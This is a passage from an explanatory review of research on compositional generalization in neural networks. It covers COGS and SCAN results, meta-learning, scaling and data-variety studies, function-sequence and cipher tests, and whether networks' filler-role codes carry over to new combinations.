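Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to English. A network reads a sentence and writes its meaning in logical notation. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat and is the one doing the smiling. The 24,155 training examples have deliberate gaps. "Hedgehog", for instance, appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog".

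Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but only 16 to 35 per cent on average across 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen are lexical: they put a familiar word in a familiar structure where it hasn't appeared before. The other three are structural. They attach a phrase to the subject when the training sentences attached phrases only to objects ("The cake on the table burned"), or nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training. Accuracy on the structural kinds was zero or close to it. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped with the lexical kinds, but a transformer five times larger did no better.

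Part of the failure may come from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how COGS writes its logical forms strongly affect the scores, so a low score needn't mean that a network can't compose meanings. Notation is a less convincing explanation for the errors on deep nesting. Kim and Linzen found that the network ended its output too early in 90.3 per cent of those errors, and that only 0.5 per cent had the right structure with the wrong variable numbers.

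The lexical kinds also require less than they seem to. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that they amount to filling fixed templates. A network could pass the hedgehog test by learning a role that any noun can fill, and still be unable to put one structure inside another.

### Practising with new words

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) shows that an ordinary transformer can pass SCAN's "jump" test if it is trained differently. Each training episode has its own small invented language. The network might see that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red ones, and then have to work out that "wif fep" means three green ones. The words mean something else in the next episode, so storing their meanings in the weights doesn't help, and the network has to find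 them in the examples and combine them. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made the episodes by swapping the meanings of existing words. The table gives error rates for the same architecture with and without this training:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in new commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
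| COGS, the 18 lexical kinds | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The ordinary transformer's error rate of 6.08 per cent shows that most of the lexical problem had been solved without meta-learning. The best average accuracy in the original COGS study was 35 per cent over 21 kinds of generalization, with almost nothing correct on the three structural kinds. Accuracy on the 18 lexical kinds must therefore have been about 0.35 × 21/18 = 41 per cent, an error rate of about 59 per cent.

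The meta-trained network still failed at structural generalization, getting every item wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three structural types in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the test item is unlike the examples in its episode. The network does bind new words to meanings, but people chose training tasks that rewarded this, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent tends to learn it without such tasks, only that it can learn it with them.

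On a test in an invented language, 25 people answered 80.7 per cent of the items correctly and the network answered 82.4 per cent. The scores are close partly because the researchers mixed human-like errors into the network's training answers at about the human rate. The human score still shows that a network that falls short of 100 per cent isn't necessarily less systematic than a person.

### More data and more varied data

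Large language models never received this special training, and for a while, increasing their size alone did little to help them handle new combinations. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues) tested models with up to 540 billion weights on turning sentences into formal meanings. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models did no better than smaller ones after fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did better when they learned from examples in the prompt instead, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

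Later work tests the amount of data separately from its variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to report two attributes, such as colour and shape, and withheld some pairs of values from training. With four times as many images of the same pairs, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on new pairs. Training on more of the possible pairs worked much better. When training included over three-quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets, and each image's vector was close to the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

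With an exact sum of this kind, very few pairs are enough. Suppose a network has seen each of three colours with only two of three shapes:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | new |
| Blue | new | seen | seen |
| Green | seen | new | seen |

The vector for a red triangle is then

red circle − blue circle + blue triangle.

Uselis and colleagues prove that two pairs per value can be enough to determine all the other pairs, however many values there are. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 pairs would determine the other 80. But their networks needed far more than two pairs per value before they learned a code that makes this possible, and pretrained image models had such a code only in part.

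Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, had more success with plain multi-layer perceptrons. In one of their set-ups, each task adds together up to three of 16 weight tables, each at one of six strengths. With three tables at a time, there are 560 × 6³ = 120,960 tasks. Larger networks and more training tasks improved performance on withheld tasks until it was nearly perfect, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The training data have to include every table often enough. They also can't split the tables into groups that never appear together, because the data then wouldn't determine the effect of mixing tables from different groups.

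Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all such tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of tables. Whether gradient descent must find that solution is still unknown.

These successes don't require syntax, because the order in which the parts are combined doesn't matter. Red plus square is the same as square plus red, and adding three weight tables gives the same task in any order. A factored representation is enough for both. The strengths in the second study also vary along a scale, which suits smooth interpolation.

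### Where larger models still fail

Griffiths and colleagues think the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever. Language models can write a proof as a Shakespearean poem, a combination unlikely to have been in their training data. But image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and they do worse on rare combinations than on common ones. People have related weaknesses, such as judging an argument valid because they believe its conclusion.

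Longer combinations cause trouble too. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web tasks from familiar components, such as standard page elements, and varied how many each task contained. The last column is what one would expect if the components failed independently, at the rate implied by the three-component tasks:

| Model | 3 components | 8 components | 8 components, if independent |
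|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% |

So putting all the components on one page somehow makes each of them harder for the models, as well as letting small errors accumulate. The paper's method, applied at test time, raised the eight-component scores to 61 and 88 per cent, so the models could handle most of these combinations with help. Both models are also small and far behind the best systems of late 2026.

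The training objective also affects generalisation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared fine-tuning a model to imitate correct answers with rewarding it for correct final outputs. The model trained by imitation overfit the combinations that were common in training, while the one trained with rewards generalised better, especially on complex combinations.

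#### New sequences that compute old functions

Some apparent successes have a simpler explanation. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One function keeps only the vowels, another returns the most frequent letter, and another sorts the letters. Two different sequences can give the same answer:

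- keep vowels, most frequent, sort: banana → aaa → a → a
- most frequent, sort, keep vowels: banana → a → a → a

These agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. A network that has learned the first sequence as a whole can therefore often answer the second without combining anything. Other changes of order do matter. If "shift" moves each letter one place along the alphabet, then

- keep vowels, shift: banana → aaa → bbb
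- shift, keep vowels: banana → cbobob → oo

When Pruthi and colleagues removed test sequences equivalent to training sequences, the accuracy of networks trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero. They found a related effect in Llama 3-8B, which predicted program outputs significantly better when its fine-tuning data included equivalent programs.

Networks trained to write out the intermediate strings can apply one familiar function at a time, but they did worse when functions appeared in different positions, or next to different functions, than in training. A slot that accepts any function would work equally well regardless of which functions had filled it in training.

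### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

McCoy and colleagues found reusable fillers and roles in nearly all the networks they examined, but networks often fail on filler-role pairs that were not in their training data. The study's hidden-combination test doesn't show whether the networks can handle new pairs, because it hid pairs from DISCOVER, not from the networks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may learn a compositional code only for the combinations they are trained on.

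McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about word2vec, whose word vectors form a simple lookup table. Suppose training produces man = (0, 1), woman = (0, −1), king = (1, 1) and queen = (1, −1). Then

king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1) = queen.

If the training text doesn't contain "queen", the other three vectors may come out the same, but training never moves the vector for "queen" from its random starting point, perhaps (0.1, 0.3). An analyst who looked only at the trained words would find tidy structure, but the model can't extend it to "queen".

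McCoy and colleagues offer the analogy only to show that the combination is possible. It is loose, because entries in a lookup table share nothing, while a transformer applies the same weights to every word in every position. Results on SCAN give it some support. In a network whose training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, the vector for "run twice" had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with that of its closest training command. For "jump twice" the figure was only 0.19, so the vector for the new combination was not close to those of related commands.

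A second explanation is that the network encodes new combinations well but its later layers can't use the code. The networks' success with "turn left" but not "jump" fits this, because they had often produced the action for "turn left" in other contexts. Uselis and colleagues also observed a middle stage that fits this explanation. A probe trained on all the pairs could read both attributes perfectly, while the network's own output layer got only 60 to 80 per cent of the new pairs right. But the vectors at that stage were not yet close to sums of attribute vectors, so the codes for new pairs may also have been in irregular places.

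Later layers may also destroy the code. Redhardt and colleagues gave some networks the list of task components directly. In the networks that failed to generalise, a linear probe could no longer recover the components from the deeper layers.

One experiment could separate the first two explanations. Train a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is never an object, then fit DISCOVER to the combinations that the network did see. The fitted formula predicts a vector for "hedgehog" as object. One can compare this with the vector that the network itself produces, then give the predicted vector to the rest of the network:

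| Explanation | Network's own vector matches the prediction | Later layers succeed with the predicted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Training never built the code for this pair | No | Yes |
| Later layers can't use the code | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

Repeating the comparison at each layer would show whether a good code is lost as it passes through the network. The puzzle may also be smaller than it seems, because much of the evidence for failure comes from small networks trained from scratch on artificial data, while the most detailed evidence for filler-role structure comes from GPT-OSS, a large pretrained model. The strongest case would be a single network that has filler-role structure and still fails on new combinations.

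### Tests that a smooth interpolator would fail

A network without reusable roles can pass many of these tests if its training examples cover the space of combinations densely, as in SCAN's random split. It may even pass the hedgehog test by treating "hedgehog" like similar words that did appear as objects in training.

Random ciphers are a better test. Pruthi and colleagues used six functions that each replace every letter with another according to a random table. Applying cipher 2 and then cipher 5 gives a different result from applying 5 and then 2. A network that hasn't learned the individual ciphers can't use the answers for one sequence to predict those for another, however similar the sequences are. The training data should include every cipher in every position, so that a failure can't be due to missing information, and no test sequence should compute the same function as a training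 sequence. To pass, a network would have to represent the order of the ciphers, so a factored representation without order wouldn't be enough.

This would still not test nesting. A test of nesting needs sentences that are nested more deeply than any in training but are not longer, since length by itself causes errors. Kim and Linzen's networks succeeded on deeper nesting only at the first unseen depth, and only when the answer was no longer than those in training.

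For large pretrained models, researchers can also generate new ciphers after training and explain them in the prompt, which ensures that the particular combinations were not in the pretraining text.
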